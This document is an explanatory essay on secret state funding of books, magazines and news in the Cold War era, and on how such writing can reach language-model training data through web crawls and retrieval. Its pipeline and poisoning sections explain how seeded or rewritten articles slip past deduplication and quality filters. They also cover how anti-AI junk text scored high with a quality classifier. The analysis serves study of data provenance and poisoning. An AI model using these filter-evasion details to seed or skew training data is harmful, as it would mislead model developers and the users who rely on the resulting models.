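# Secret state publishing campaigns and the manipulation of AI training data

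## How texts reach readers, and how they reach language models

Governments sometimes secretly pay for books, magazines and news articles. A subscriber to the London monthly *Encounter* in 1955 did not know that the CIA was helping to fund it. Companies that train language models, programs that learn to produce text from billions of web pages, are now in a similar position because they do not know who paid for the writing on most of those pages.

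### Hidden payers and false names

Covert sponsorship means paying for a work while hiding the payer from its readers, and often from its author as well. The money usually travels through a conduit, a foundation or company that disguises its source. The Church Committee, which investigated the American intelligence agencies for the U.S. Senate in 1975 and 1976, found that the CIA had used both real charitable foundations and invented ones. According to a 1966 CIA study, the real ones worked better because they reassured an organisation's own members, as well as its critics, that its income was private and respectable. The committee looked at 700 grants above $10,000 that 164 foundations, excluding Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, made between 1963 and 1966, and found CIA money in at least 108.

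Seeding means placing many texts where others will collect, copy or cite them, in order to shift the overall content of a collection. A state can do this under its own name or in secret. The best-known recent suspect is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites.

Officials sort propaganda by colour, according to what the audience learns about its source. *Principles to Assure Coordination of Gray Activities*, a secret paper from the mid-1950s, gives the standard American definitions. It was written by the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated such work for the National Security Council. The government acknowledges white material as its own. Grey material hides its true source, either by carrying no attribution or by plausibly seeming to come from a private American or a friendly local. Black material appears to come from someone else, usually an enemy, and the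 government would deny any part in it. According to the Board, grey material was useful because an audience would accept a viewpoint more readily if it did not look like an official statement.

The line between grey and black propaganda depends on the definition. A secretly subsidised magazine that presents itself as independent is grey by the Board's definition, because its apparent source is private and friendly. Some twenty years later, the Church Committee's glossary applied "black" to any propaganda that purports to come from a source other than the true one, which could include the same magazine. In *Techniques of Covert Propaganda*, Cormac (2019) published a 1960 brief by the Information Research Department, the British Foreign Office's propaganda unit. He points out that its officials cared about traceability. A black operation should leave no evidence of Western inspiration, while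 one that the government could deny, though with some embarrassment, was only "disavowable". Some scholars also require black propaganda to be false. The simplest usage classifies propaganda only by whether its source is stated, hidden or falsely attributed.

That usage has the advantage of not depending on whether a text is true, since secretly funded writing need not contain invented content. The Church Committee found that in some cases CIA funding mainly let people do what they already wanted to do. Many recipients were "unwitting", meaning they did not know about the CIA's involvement. An unwitting author who would have written the same book anyway has not fabricated anything, though the book may not have been printed without the subsidy. American Foreign Relations' *Types of propaganda* counts this kind of help to groups with useful views as grey propaganda.

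In 1956 the British forged an Egyptian government leaflet that proposed supplying oil to "friends" and denying it to "enemies", and it circulated among the American oil companies. The content of a forgery could still be partly true. The 1960 brief advised that a black pamphlet should expose a fact that the communists wanted to conceal.

A fact-checker can catch a forgery, but would find nothing false in a sincere and accurate article that a state chose to fund. A thousand such articles can still distort the mix of writing on a subject that is available as training data.

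### One page's path into a model

Suppose a ministry's press office writes an article praising a new dam, and a regional newspaper publishes it in print and online under a staff reporter's name.

Next, a crawler probably copies the text. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, and the resulting copy of a large part of the public web is called a web crawl. The best-known public one comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained with filtered versions of its data.

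No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl decides what to fetch first partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the core of the web. The score of a site x is H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path to x from another site y, and the sum covers all other sites. A newspaper scores high if many sites can reach it in one or two links. Anyone who wants a crawler to collect their pages therefore has a reason to build links to them.

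Site owners can also refuse access by listing what crawlers should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl's crawler obeys. Search Engine Journal reported that roughly 492,000 sites name this crawler in the file, and that about 95% of those mentions block it. Many of the blocks are probably hosting-service defaults that the owner never considered. Whether deliberate or not, the blocks affect some kinds of material more than others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, observe that traditional publishers of good material are making it harder to get, while governments have long made theirs free.

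Most companies do not publish how they process a web crawl, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for each stage in preparing the web text for the model of the same name.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw text from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
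| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Filtering is mostly crude. The team removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves or contained stock spam phrases, and finally anything not in English. None of these tests concerns who wrote a page or who paid for it. An English version of the dam article would easily pass them.

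Other developers filter differently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that 33.2% of raw Common Crawl pages that pass the language check survive the filters of FineWeb, a widely used training set, and 46.8% survive those of C4, an older one. A page that one developer discards may well end up in another's training data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes that FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and the web portion of Olmo's data all derive from Common Crawl, so one successful visit by Common Crawl's crawler can make a page available for training many models.

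Removing duplicates matters more for seeding. A thousand identical copies of the dam article count as one. To find near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues gave each document a short fingerprint, grouped documents with matching fingerprints, and compared pairs within each group by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of text fragments two documents share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. Copies that differ only in a header or footer score close to 1, and only one is kept. Thorough rewrites score low and are all kept, so a campaign that pays for rewriting gets more past this step than one that copies and pastes.

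From each group of near-copies, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. This could unintentionally obscure a text's state origin. If the ministry posted the dam article on its own site and the newspaper's crawler-friendly reprint entered the crawl a month later, the team would keep the reprint and discard the ministry's copy.

Each remaining page received a topic label and a quality score. The scoring program was trained to rate text that resembles chatbot answers and plain-language explanations above ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. A clearly written piece on how the dam will control floods could score well, regardless of who commissioned it.

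Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole collection. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually follows, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make −log p smaller on average. Olmo 3's largest version was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Beam, a larger model from the company Reflection, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The dam article is a few hundred of those tokens. Like every other page on the subject, it changes the parameters slightly, and the finished model contains no list of the pages that changed them.

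Post-training takes place after the model has already learned from the dam article, and it shapes how the model answers users. Developers show the model examples of good answers, train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and reward it for succeeding at tasks. They can, for example, teach it to be cautious about politics. But the model's general competence with language comes mainly from pretraining, and the later stages refine particular abilities, according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025).

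### Retrieval, the other way in

A chatbot can also find the article without having been trained on it. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model draws on them for its answer, but its parameters do not change.

Retrieval and training differ in how the operator of a chatbot can fix the problem. If the operator learns that the newspaper a chatbot retrieves from prints text supplied by the ministry, the operator can block the site, and the chatbot won't use it in its next answer. Reprints on other sites need blocking too, which is tedious but possible. Retrieval also lets users inspect the sources, because the system can link to each document it used.

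Waight and colleagues note that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training texts from a trained model without damaging it. The sure remedy is to delete the pages and train again, which can happen only after someone has noticed the problem. For the largest Olmo 3 model, which is small by the standards of 2026, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. In the meantime, a developer can use post-training to discourage certain answers, but this leaves in place whatever the model learned from the texts.

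### When does it count as poisoning?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data in order to change what a model does, so the definition depends on intent.

In some cases the intent to manipulate training data is plain, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Opponents of AI run programs that feed crawlers endless junk, openly hoping to spoil any model trained on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the output of one such program, Iocaine, on the filters behind the DCLM training set. The early filters removed all of it, but when the researchers ran the same text directly through the quality-scoring program, 89.7% of it scored high enough to keep.

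Other people also want to influence models, but nobody calls them poisoners. Common Crawl itself publishes advice to businesses on why their content needs to be in AI training data and how to check that crawlers can reach it. A hotel chain that follows this advice hopes to change a model's output, if only to get its hotels mentioned.

State media are harder to classify. When a government sends scripted articles to every newspaper in the country, many copies appear online and end up in the web crawls used to train language models. The government may also censor replies, which keeps opposing views out of the training data. But governments used these methods on human readers long before language models existed, and would presumably continue if the models disappeared. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism conceptually similar to data poisoning, but say it does not necessarily require intent.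 They believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but worry that states may exploit it deliberately in future.

Articles meant to influence language models would look the same as articles meant only for human readers. Once officials know that their articles also reach models, they have one more reason to publish them, but outsiders can't tell from the articles how much that reason counted. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as leaked instructions or a site that is plainly built for web crawlers and has hardly any human visitors. Intent matters a good deal to anyone who wants to accuse a government of an attack, but it may not matter much to someone assembling a training set, since the model learns from the text either way.

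### What the record holds

Provenance is the record of who wrote a text, who paid for it, who altered it and who hosted it. A web crawl preserves some of this. Common Crawl keeps the full response each server sends to its crawler, so a researcher can find out which site hosted the dam article. But the archive does not contain the payer's name if the page never gave it, and covertly sponsored pages leave it out.

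Evidence on state-directed text has to come from several sources. Archives show who paid and what they hoped to achieve, but only as far as the files are open, and even the 1960 British brief still has lines blacked out. They rarely show whether any reader changed their mind. The press reports and official inquiries that exposed campaigns provide dates, which can be used to work out how long a campaign stayed secret, but only for those that were exposed.

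To study language models, researchers can audit a corpus by searching an open training collection for text of known origin. An audit alone measures how much of that text the collection contains, but it doesn't show how the text affects models. To establish cause, researchers need controlled experiments that compare a model trained on a known amount of the text with one trained without it. Outsiders can seldom afford to do this except with small models. Tests of chatbots record the answers the public gets. They are the hardest to interpret, because a slanted answer may come from pretraining, from post-training or from a page the system looked up while answering.

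## Books that states paid for in secret

Secret state funding of books is among the best-documented kinds of covert sponsorship. The U.S. Senate investigated it in the 1970s, former staff have written about their work, and Britain has since opened many of its own files.

Accounts of these programmes often mix up two activities. A state can buy existing books and get them to people who could not otherwise read them, or it can pay for books that might not have been written or printed without the money. Only the second adds new text for a librarian or a company with a web crawler to collect later.

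The CIA secretly distributed books and also paid for new ones to be published. It is usually said to have distributed close to 10 million copies and funded well over 1,000 titles. Readers who confuse the two figures could conclude that the CIA had millions of new books created.

### Sending existing books east

From July 1956 to September 1991 the CIA secretly sent Western and émigré literature to readers in communist Europe. Samuel Walker, an official of the Free Europe Committee in New York, started the programme, and George Minden, a refugee from Romania, ran it from 1959 until it closed. The fullest account comes from Alfred Reisch, who worked on the Hungarian side of the programme from 1960 to 1974 and later studied its surviving papers.

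The book programme first operated through the Free Europe Committee, which appeared to be a private body and also ran Radio Free Europe. After the press revealed the committee's CIA funding in 1967, the programme needed another name, and in 1970 it moved to a front called the International Advisory Council. By the time it ended, the programme was called the International Literary Centre.

Walker and his CIA overseers expected to mail more items than the censors could inspect. Their rules from September 1956 required every item to appear under the name of a cover organisation and ruled out total attacks on communism. They wanted to reach what they called the "controlling apparatus", meaning officials, factory managers, journalists, teachers and others the regimes relied on. In the first month they posted 6,538 items from only eleven titles.

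Many of the early senders were invented. Walker's staff came to prefer real publishers and institutions because they made the censors less suspicious, much as the CIA found that real foundations were better conduits than fake ones. By 1962 more than 500 publishers, libraries, universities and other organizations were mailing about 100,000 books a year in their own names. The staff also sent out catalogues of free books to choose from. Readers who replied often suggested friends, and the mailing list grew. In 1962, under a special arrangement, the French National Library included 420 strongly political books chosen by the Free Europe Committee in its shipments to 70 Polish libraries.

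From 1958 the programme also gave books to East Europeans visiting the West, through émigré bookshops, libraries and clubs in London, Paris and other cities. This got around the postal censors, so it suited the most political titles. A Polish show-jumping team took more than 70 books home and hid most of them in the horses' hay. Sowiński, in *CIA Covert Book Program*, describes pocket-sized editions with type so small that reading it required very good eyesight.

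In 1968, which Minden called "the best year", his staff distributed 327,628 books and periodicals, a third of them by hand. Reisch's figures for the years with surviving records follow.

| Period | Books and periodicals distributed |
|---|---|
| July 1956 to December 1963 | 1,010,532 |
| 1964 | 167,474 |
| 1965 | 187,733 |
| 1966 | 195,703 |
| 1967 | 273,113 |
| 1968 | 327,628 |
| 1969 | 274,009 |
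| January to June 1970 | 110,977 |
| July 1970 to June 1973 | 687,000 |

The yearly figures add up to about 3.2 million. Estimates of the programme's full total range from 2 million to 10 million. The running total passes 2 million during 1968, so the lowest estimates can only be right if they cover just the first dozen years or some narrower category.

The 10 million figure is harder to check. Minden wrote in 1991 that the total was "close to 10 million". The Wilson Center's *The West's Secret Plan for the Mind* (2008), a summary of a talk by Reisch, repeats the figure, as does Sowiński. David Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, gives "as many as 10 million" in a book review the agency published in 2025. These estimates are probably not independent, since nobody has found the regular reports for the years after mid-1973.

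Still, Minden's number is plausible. By his account, the programme distributed close to 300,000 items annually in its last years. At that rate, the eighteen years without full records would add about 5.5 million items and bring the total to 8.7 million. Minden also counted mailings to the Soviet Union, which the table mostly leaves out. A separate CIA-funded operation handled those mailings until 1975.

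The total for 1982 depends heavily on whether newspapers and journals count as books. Minden's summary for that year lists 871,300 items, far more than in the "best year" of 1968, but 345,000 were copies of one Russian newspaper and another 211,000 were copies of a handful of journals. Without these, the total is about 315,000.

Most of the copies were of works that already existed, such as Orwell's *1984*, Camus's *The Rebel*, dictionaries and medical textbooks. But according to Leonard Baldyga, a retired American diplomat who reviewed Reisch's book on the programme, Minden's organisation also paid émigré publishers to translate Western authors into the languages of the target countries, and its staff and advisers sometimes wrote a book when no suitable one existed. The 1982 summary includes 36,000 copies of 18 books that the programme published itself for Poland. A Polish translation adds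 new text in Polish even if the original was published years earlier. Nobody has counted how many translations the programme paid for.

### Causing new books to exist

The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) is the standard source on the CIA's own publishing. The committee found that the CIA had "produced, subsidized or sponsored" well over a thousand books before the end of 1967. Well over 200 of these came in 1967 alone, so the work was probably still growing when press exposure cut it back that year.

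The thousand titles included translations as well as new works. Among the books of 1967 were a Swahili translation of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Russian translations of T. S. Eliot, books on wildlife and safaris, and a parody of Mao's little red book called *Quotations from Chairman Liu*. The CIA also subsidised books that their authors would have written anyway. The committee's count is therefore an upper limit on the number of original works from that period that would not exist without the CIA, and the true number may be much lower.

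Copies of the report differ on what share of the books were in English. The Senate's copy has "25 percent". The machine-read text of a copy that the CIA (1986) sent to Senate staff has "2.5 percent", and a speck on the page could account for the difference. The larger figure is much more likely, because 2.5% would be only about 25 or 30 books. Frederick Praeger, a New York publisher, said that he alone had brought out 20 to 25 volumes in which the CIA had an interest, and several other American houses published others.

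In 1961 the chief of the CIA's Covert Action Staff listed five things that the agency could do with books in secret:

- publish or distribute them abroad without revealing American influence, by subsidising foreign publications or booksellers;
- publish books that an open link to the U.S. government would "contaminate", especially if the author was in a delicate position;
- publish books for operational reasons, whether or not they would sell;
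- set up or subsidise local and international organisations to publish or distribute books;
- encourage unknown foreign authors to write politically significant books, by paying them directly or going through agents and publishers.

The last of these is the clearest case of adding text, since it begins before there is a manuscript. The third can also add text if no commercial publisher would have taken the book. The first two may only help a finished work reach more readers. For example, the Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas wrote *The New Class*, an attack on communist officialdom, on his own initiative. Crewdson reported in *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built by the C.I.A.* (The New York Times, December 1977) that Praeger published the book in 1957 and that a CIA officer then arranged for its translation and worldwide distribution.

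Most authors did not know about the subsidy. But the chief of the Covert Action Staff saw advantages in dealing with writers directly. The CIA could explain its intentions in detail, supply material for the book and check the manuscript at every stage. It would usually keep control by paying writers for their time, or by advancing them money that they might have to repay. A writer paid this way is close to a contractor, and the book may contain whatever the client ordered.

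The CIA's Far East Division conceived one such book, on the conflict in Indochina, in 1954. A major American publisher under contract to the agency published it in French and English. Copies went to foreign embassies in the United States and to selected newspaper and magazine editors there and abroad. Another book was about a student from a developing country who had studied in a communist one. Two large American magazines ran condensed versions. The CBS commentator Eric Sevareid, evidently unaware that the CIA had produced the book, suggested that America's propaganda services might flood foreign university towns with it. The description fits *On the Tiger's Back* (1962) by Aderogba Ajao, a Nigerian who had studied in East Germany. Crewdson's intelligence sources named it as a book the CIA had assisted.

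Writers who worked for the CIA did not always write propaganda for it. Peter Matthiessen began a novel in Paris in the early 1950s while working for the agency, which used his writing as cover. Crewdson found no evidence that the agency tried to control what Matthiessen wrote. A list of authors with CIA connections would therefore be a poor guide to which books contained propaganda.

### The Penkovsky Papers

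Oleg Penkovsky was a Soviet military intelligence colonel who passed secrets to the Americans and the British until the Soviet authorities caught and executed him. In 1965 the New York publisher Doubleday released *The Penkovskiy Papers*, supposedly his diary. According to the Church Committee, people knowingly working for the CIA had written it, using material from the real case. The CIA set up a trust fund to sell the rights, and the publisher did not know of any government interest. The agency wanted the book for operational reasons, but it was also a commercial success.

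The trust fund hid the source of a manuscript rather than the source of money, as most conduits do. Doubleday was paying for the book, so it had less reason to suspect a sponsor than a publisher that had received a grant would have had.

Much of the information in the book may have been accurate, since it drew on the case files, but its stated origin was false. Readers believed they had a man's private account of his own life, which they would naturally trust more than a CIA summary of the same facts.

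Crewdson noticed one clue in the text: the book spelled the colonel's name in the CIA's own style of transliteration, with "-iy" where most newspapers wrote "-y". Such clues can survive when the paperwork is unavailable, but few readers would have known what the spelling meant.

### Background Books

Britain's Information Research Department paid for books in ways that looked like ordinary publishing. Christopher Mayhew, the junior minister who proposed the department, suggested in December 1947 that it should produce a book on the merits of British social democracy. He advised against selling an English edition in Britain, because critics could say public money was being spent on domestic politics, but he thought a limited private circulation to "key people" there would be extremely helpful. The following year he described how the department might give a "hidden subsidy" to an anti-communist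 committee in the labour movement by buying copies of the committee's publication and having British information officers distribute them.

Bulk purchase became one of the department's standard tools for books. *How the FO waged secret propaganda war in Britain* (Fletcher, Brock and Kelly, 1978), an investigation for The Observer, traced much of the money through a small company called Ampersand. The company's founder was Leslie Sheridan, a wartime intelligence man who was later the department's deputy head. Stephen Watts, its director from 1953, discussed possible titles with the heads of the department, then commissioned and edited the books. Watts created Background Books, a series of more than 100 volumes. Two small firms published the series from 1950 to 1960, and then Bodley Head, a well-known London publisher, took it over.

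The department bought up to several hundred copies of some titles to distribute overseas. A publisher assured of such a sale runs less risk and may accept a book that would otherwise lose money. The department also covered production costs for titles under Ampersand's own imprint, and paid Ampersand's office bills and authors' fees.

Ampersand's accounts for 1967 to 1976 show £55,991 paid to Bodley Head and £89,670 in reimbursed expenses, which Watts said had come from the department. Auditors checked the accounts each year, and the Foreign Office received a copy. Bodley Head could not confirm the payments. Its managing director, Max Reinhardt, said the firm had an orthodox publishing arrangement with Watts and that he knew nothing of the Foreign Office connection. His account is believable, since an order for several hundred copies from a small company would not by itself suggest that a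 government was involved.

In 1978, British public, school and university libraries still held some of the books the department had supported with secret payments. Mayhew defended the work by saying that the department dealt in "true facts" and had to counter illusions about Stalin.

It is hard to say how much of this writing would have existed anyway. Watts commissioned many of the books after talking to officials, which suggests that the department influenced the choice of subjects from the start. But *Books as Cultural Diplomacy* (Igrek, 2020), a thesis based on the department's files, counts more than 100 titles that the department supported in English or in translation, including works by George Orwell, Bertrand Russell and Arthur Koestler. None of these writers needed the Foreign Office to be published in English, though foreign editions may have depended on it.

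More recently declassified files show a wider range of books. *Covert Operations* (Cobain, 2026) reports that the department paid historians to write anti-communist works and produced romantic novels in Arabic with messages against communism and Arab nationalism. A search for political books will therefore miss some of what states have sponsored.

### Wellington House and the Soviet bloc

The British government had done something similar in the First World War. In September 1914 it set up a secret propaganda bureau at Wellington House in London, under the politician Charles Masterman. He enlisted famous writers, including Arthur Conan Doyle and John Galsworthy, and had commercial publishers such as Hodder & Stoughton issue the bureau's books and pamphlets under the publishers' own names. Sir Gilbert Parker, a novelist and member of parliament, posted many of them to influential Americans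 with a personal note, as if he were a private citizen sharing what he had read. In 1917 the bureau became part of a new Department of Information.

The evidence for this arrangement is good. Parker described his American work in a 1918 magazine article, and some of the bureau's reports and a catalogue of its publications survive. Many of its working papers are lost, so it is easier to show that Wellington House distributed a book than that it caused someone to write it.

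Communist states also sponsored books in secret. In 1968 Julius Mader, an East German writer, published *Who's Who in CIA*, an English-language directory of supposed American agents. Files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, later showed that Mader was one of its officers. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who defected in 1968, said his service had helped to prepare the book and that only about half the people in it worked for the CIA. The case is strong because the evidence comes from both the sponsor's files and a defector who left long before those files opened.

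There is less evidence about the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain, brought out handwritten notes that record secret payments to Carlo Marzani, a left-wing publisher in New York. Outsiders cannot check the notes against the files he took them from. A former CIA man's recollection is even weaker evidence. He told Crewdson that Moscow directly financed nearly every left-wing newspaper in Europe after the war, but he had worked for a rival service and offered no documents.

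No investigators have had the access to the KGB's files that the Church Committee had to the CIA's, so there is no Soviet total to compare with the CIA's thousand books. The American programme looks larger in the record partly because American senators had the power to investigate it.

### How foreign propaganda came home

The CIA aimed its propaganda at foreigners and said it took care not to influence Americans. Its officers still expected some of the material to reach readers in the United States, and called this "fallout".

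In 1967, after newspapers had exposed several of its fronts, the CIA stopped publishing in the United States. Desmond FitzGerald, who ran its clandestine operations, ordered that it would "under no circumstances" publish books, magazines or newspapers there. He wrote in the same order that fallout there from foreign publications the CIA supported was "inevitable and consequently permissible".

The rule therefore affected where the CIA published its books more than whether Americans could read them. The Church Committee reported that about 250 more books appeared abroad over the next several years, most of them in foreign languages. The CIA refused to give the committee many of the titles and authors, but it described some of the subjects, including commercial law in South Vietnam, the prospects for European union and Chile under Salvador Allende. Without the titles, nobody can look for these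 books in a library catalogue or in a model's training data.

A former head of clandestine operations told the committee why fallout could not be stopped. In the nineteenth century, he said, British intelligence could plant an outrageous story in a local paper abroad and be fairly confident that nobody elsewhere would hear of it. By the 1970s, the Associated Press might pick it up and carry it to American newspapers. He still thought it would be foolish to give up such operations. Other former officers told Crewdson that they had worried about this "blow-back", particularly because some of the material was deliberately misleading or false, but could not prevent it.

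Some of the books were meant to reach American readers. CIA records from 1967, cited by the Church Committee, show that certain books about China went mainly to American readers first and to other countries only afterwards. Several received wide attention in the American press, often alongside the journalist Edgar Snow's more sympathetic work. E. Howard Hunt, who had handled the CIA's contacts with American publishers, testified that English-language books from Praeger had to be reviewed, bought and read in the United States because Praeger was a commercial American publisher. Officials justified this by saying the ultimate target was foreign. Hunt thought it "highly arguable" how much of Praeger's output had any impact abroad.

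The committee also found that, at least once, a CIA contract writer had reviewed a CIA book in The New York Times, but it named neither the writer nor the book. Crewdson's sources identified the book as *Escape from Red China*, the story of a Chinese defector, and the reviewer as Richard L. Walker, a scholar whose review appeared on 11 November 1962. Walker said he had worked for the CIA under contract as a consultant and lecturer before and after the review, but not when he wrote it, and that he did not know the agency had produced the book. The publisher's president said he had not known this either. Their statements leave some doubt about whether the CIA arranged the review.

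Even if it did not, a careful reader who compared the book with its review would have come away with more confidence than was justified, because the book and its reviewer both had links to the same agency. People rely on reviews to tell them whether a book is sound, and they assume that the reviewer has no connection with whoever paid for it.

The CIA's propaganda reached American readers more easily through news than through books. The agency owned two news services in Europe, and more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. To limit the damage, the agency told a senior official at each of the major American dailies that it controlled the services, but the papers' readers had no such warning. During the CIA's campaign around the Chilean election of 1970, a cable reported with apparent satisfaction that the campaign's themes had also appeared in The New York Times and The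 Washington Post.

British officials noticed the same effect in the 1980s. A small unit in the Foreign Office had carried on the Information Research Department's secret news work after the department officially closed in 1977. Cobain reports that the unit's staff were pleased to see Chinese news agencies repeating stories the unit had placed in African newspapers. A reader in China would have seen a Chinese agency's story with an African source, and would have had no reason to suspect British involvement.

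The CIA's black propaganda hid its source so well that it might mislead American officials. A regulation therefore required the operations staff to warn the agency's analysts whenever such material could influence senior officials or intelligence estimates. The CIA also coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau. In effect, the government kept its own private record of where the material came from. According to the Church Committee, no mechanism protected Congress or the public from this propaganda.

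In 1974 and 1975 the CIA gave $170,000 a year for the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had inspired. The South Vietnamese embassy sent the resulting magazine to the office of every senator and representative while Congress was debating American involvement in Vietnam. The committee found no sign in the CIA's records that the agency had intended the magazine to reach Congress.

The committee thought that fallout was probably most serious where the public depended on a "polluted" channel for information about a subject. If few news organisations could reach a remote country, coverage of events there would reflect whatever propaganda dominated the local press, even in reports published elsewhere in the world. Scholars of a closed country might also rely heavily on CIA-funded material without knowing it. Americans in the 1960s had little information about China and could seldom go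 there, so a book by a Chinese defector had more influence than it would have had if thousands of independent authors had been writing about the country. From its evidence, the committee concluded only that the CIA "may have helped shape" American attitudes to China.

This argument concerns topic share, the fraction of all documents on one subject that come from a given source. A few hundred books were a tiny part of everything published in English over two decades, but several on daily life under Mao could have made up much of what an American library held on that subject. Search engine researchers call a subject a data void when so little reliable text exists on it that a few sources dominate. The committee described much the same problem before the web existed.

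### Did the books change anyone's mind?

In 1961 the chief of the Covert Action Staff wrote that a single book could change a reader's attitudes and actions more than any other medium could, and that this happened often enough to make books the most important weapon of long-range propaganda. The passages that the committee published contain no evidence for this.

The best evidence comes from the mailing programme, whose staff carefully counted the letters they received. In 1967 they logged 65,306 responses and 60,102 requests for books. In 1969 recipients acknowledged 91,834 books, 55% of those the staff had posted. Reisch concludes that the programme "had a very significant impact and a durable influence" on intellectuals, professionals and students.

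The letters show that a large share of the books arrived. The true share was probably higher than the acknowledgements suggest, since many people would not have replied, or would not have dared to. The letters also show that people wanted the books. A journalist in Warsaw predicted that the few available copies would circulate until they fell apart. Black-market prices are further evidence of demand, and buyers had less reason than letter-writers to flatter the sender. Czesław Miłosz's *The Captive Mind*, a study of how intellectuals submit to communist rule, sold in Poland for at least 400 złotys.

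The letters are a weak measure of influence, though, because they came from people who liked what they had received and felt safe saying so. By the end of 1959, Bulgaria had received about 128,000 items, 19% of the total. Yet only about 8% of the responses had come from Bulgaria, Romania and the three Baltic republics combined, while 71% had come from Poland. These differences probably reflect the severity of each country's police and postal censorship at least as much as the effect of the books.

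People who asked for a banned critique of communism may already have been critical of it. The staff recorded what readers thought of the books after they arrived, but had no measure of what those readers had believed beforehand and no comparison with similar people who had received nothing. A letter of thanks for a dictionary or an art book is even weaker evidence of political influence. One editor of a Polish literary monthly wrote that without the help of his émigré contacts, he "would cease to exist intellectually". That is strong evidence that the books mattered to him, but he may have held the same political views all along.

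Baldyga lists five tests of success that the historian Mark Kramer proposed in his introduction to Reisch's book. The first two are how many books the programme distributed and whether the intended people received and read them. The third is whether the books changed political views in the desired direction, the fourth is how hard the authorities tried to stop them, and the fifth is what difference the programme made to the outcome of the Cold War. Baldyga thinks Reisch's evidence clearly meets all five. The evidence is good on the first two and respectable on the fourth, but on the third it consists mainly of letters, and the fifth depends on the third.

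Robarge, the CIA historian, also finds Reisch's case compelling. He adds that reviewers and authors in the communist countries increasingly discussed the books, and that the authorities went to great lengths to intercept them. In December 1976 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Soviet leadership that Western books and newspapers were causing bad behaviour among students. Either he took the books seriously or he found it useful to say so, since blaming foreign literature meant he did not have to ask whether the students had their own reasons for discontent.

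Most of the people who have assessed the programme had some stake in it. Reisch had worked for it, Baldyga had spent years promoting American culture in the same countries, and Robarge works for the agency that funded it. This does not necessarily make their figures wrong, but their confident claims about the programme's influence call for more caution than their counts of parcels.

Sowiński, who studied the Polish side partly through the files of the communist secret services, is more careful. He calls the programme's impact on people's minds "very hard to measure", but thinks that books helped Polish dissidents work out their political strategy and build their own underground publishing scene. This claim is narrower and more plausible than one of mass persuasion, because the dissidents had already made up their minds and needed something to read, argue over and reprint.

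## Journals and films that states paid for in secret

A state that secretly pays for a magazine instead of a single book gets new writing every month, mostly from authors it has never dealt with, because the editor finds them and chooses among their work. From 1950 to 1966 the CIA paid for a group of magazines through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of writers, scholars and artists based in Paris.

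The best inside account is Michael Warner's *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (1999). Warner worked on the CIA's history staff, so he could read the operation's files, but he was also judging his own employer. The agency classified the study as secret. A government panel has since released more of it on appeal, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeal Release on CIA History 1999* (2024). Long passages are still missing, including much of what Warner wrote about the Congress's budget.

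### How the Congress worked

In January 1950 Michael Josselson, who worked in Berlin for the CIA's covert operations office, sent Washington a plan for a conference of Western intellectuals. The Soviet Union was holding large "peace" conferences for writers and artists, and Josselson wanted a response that was more cultural than political. He added that a permanent committee could keep up the momentum if it had the right people and "a certain amount of funds". Frank Wisner, the head of the office, approved $50,000 in April. The conference opened in West Berlin on 26 June, with almost 200 delegates and 4,000 spectators.

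According to Warner's CIA history, most of the money for the American delegates' tickets already passed through two other organisations, one of which was the Free Europe Committee. The most visible organiser, the American journalist Melvin Lasky, did not yet know that the CIA was interested. Wisner wanted Lasky kept out of sight because he worked for the American occupation government, which made the event look official. Josselson objected that nobody else could have attracted so many Europeans.

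The Congress then became permanent, with Josselson as its administrative secretary until 1967. At its height it was active in 35 countries and published more than 20 magazines. The CIA history lists national committees in 19 countries, six major journals and ten more associated with the organisation in June 1960. The larger totals probably include countries without a full committee and magazines that existed only in other years.

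Wisner's office supported what it called the "non-Communist left", meaning socialists and liberals who had turned against Stalin. It thought they could compete with communism's moral appeal better than conservatives could. Wisner also wanted to show Europeans that America was not a cultural desert.

Much of the money came through the Farfield Foundation in New York, whose president, Julius Fleischmann, was rich. The foundation also supported a Shakespeare festival in Connecticut. Irving Kristol, the first American editor of the Congress's London magazine *Encounter*, later recalled Fleischmann's yacht and a cocktail party where he met the other trustees, who all looked "fearfully rich". *Encounter* lost about $40,000 a year, and Kristol found it entirely plausible that Fleischmann and the trustees were covering the loss. If he had investigated, he would have found a real foundation whose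 trustees could easily afford to.

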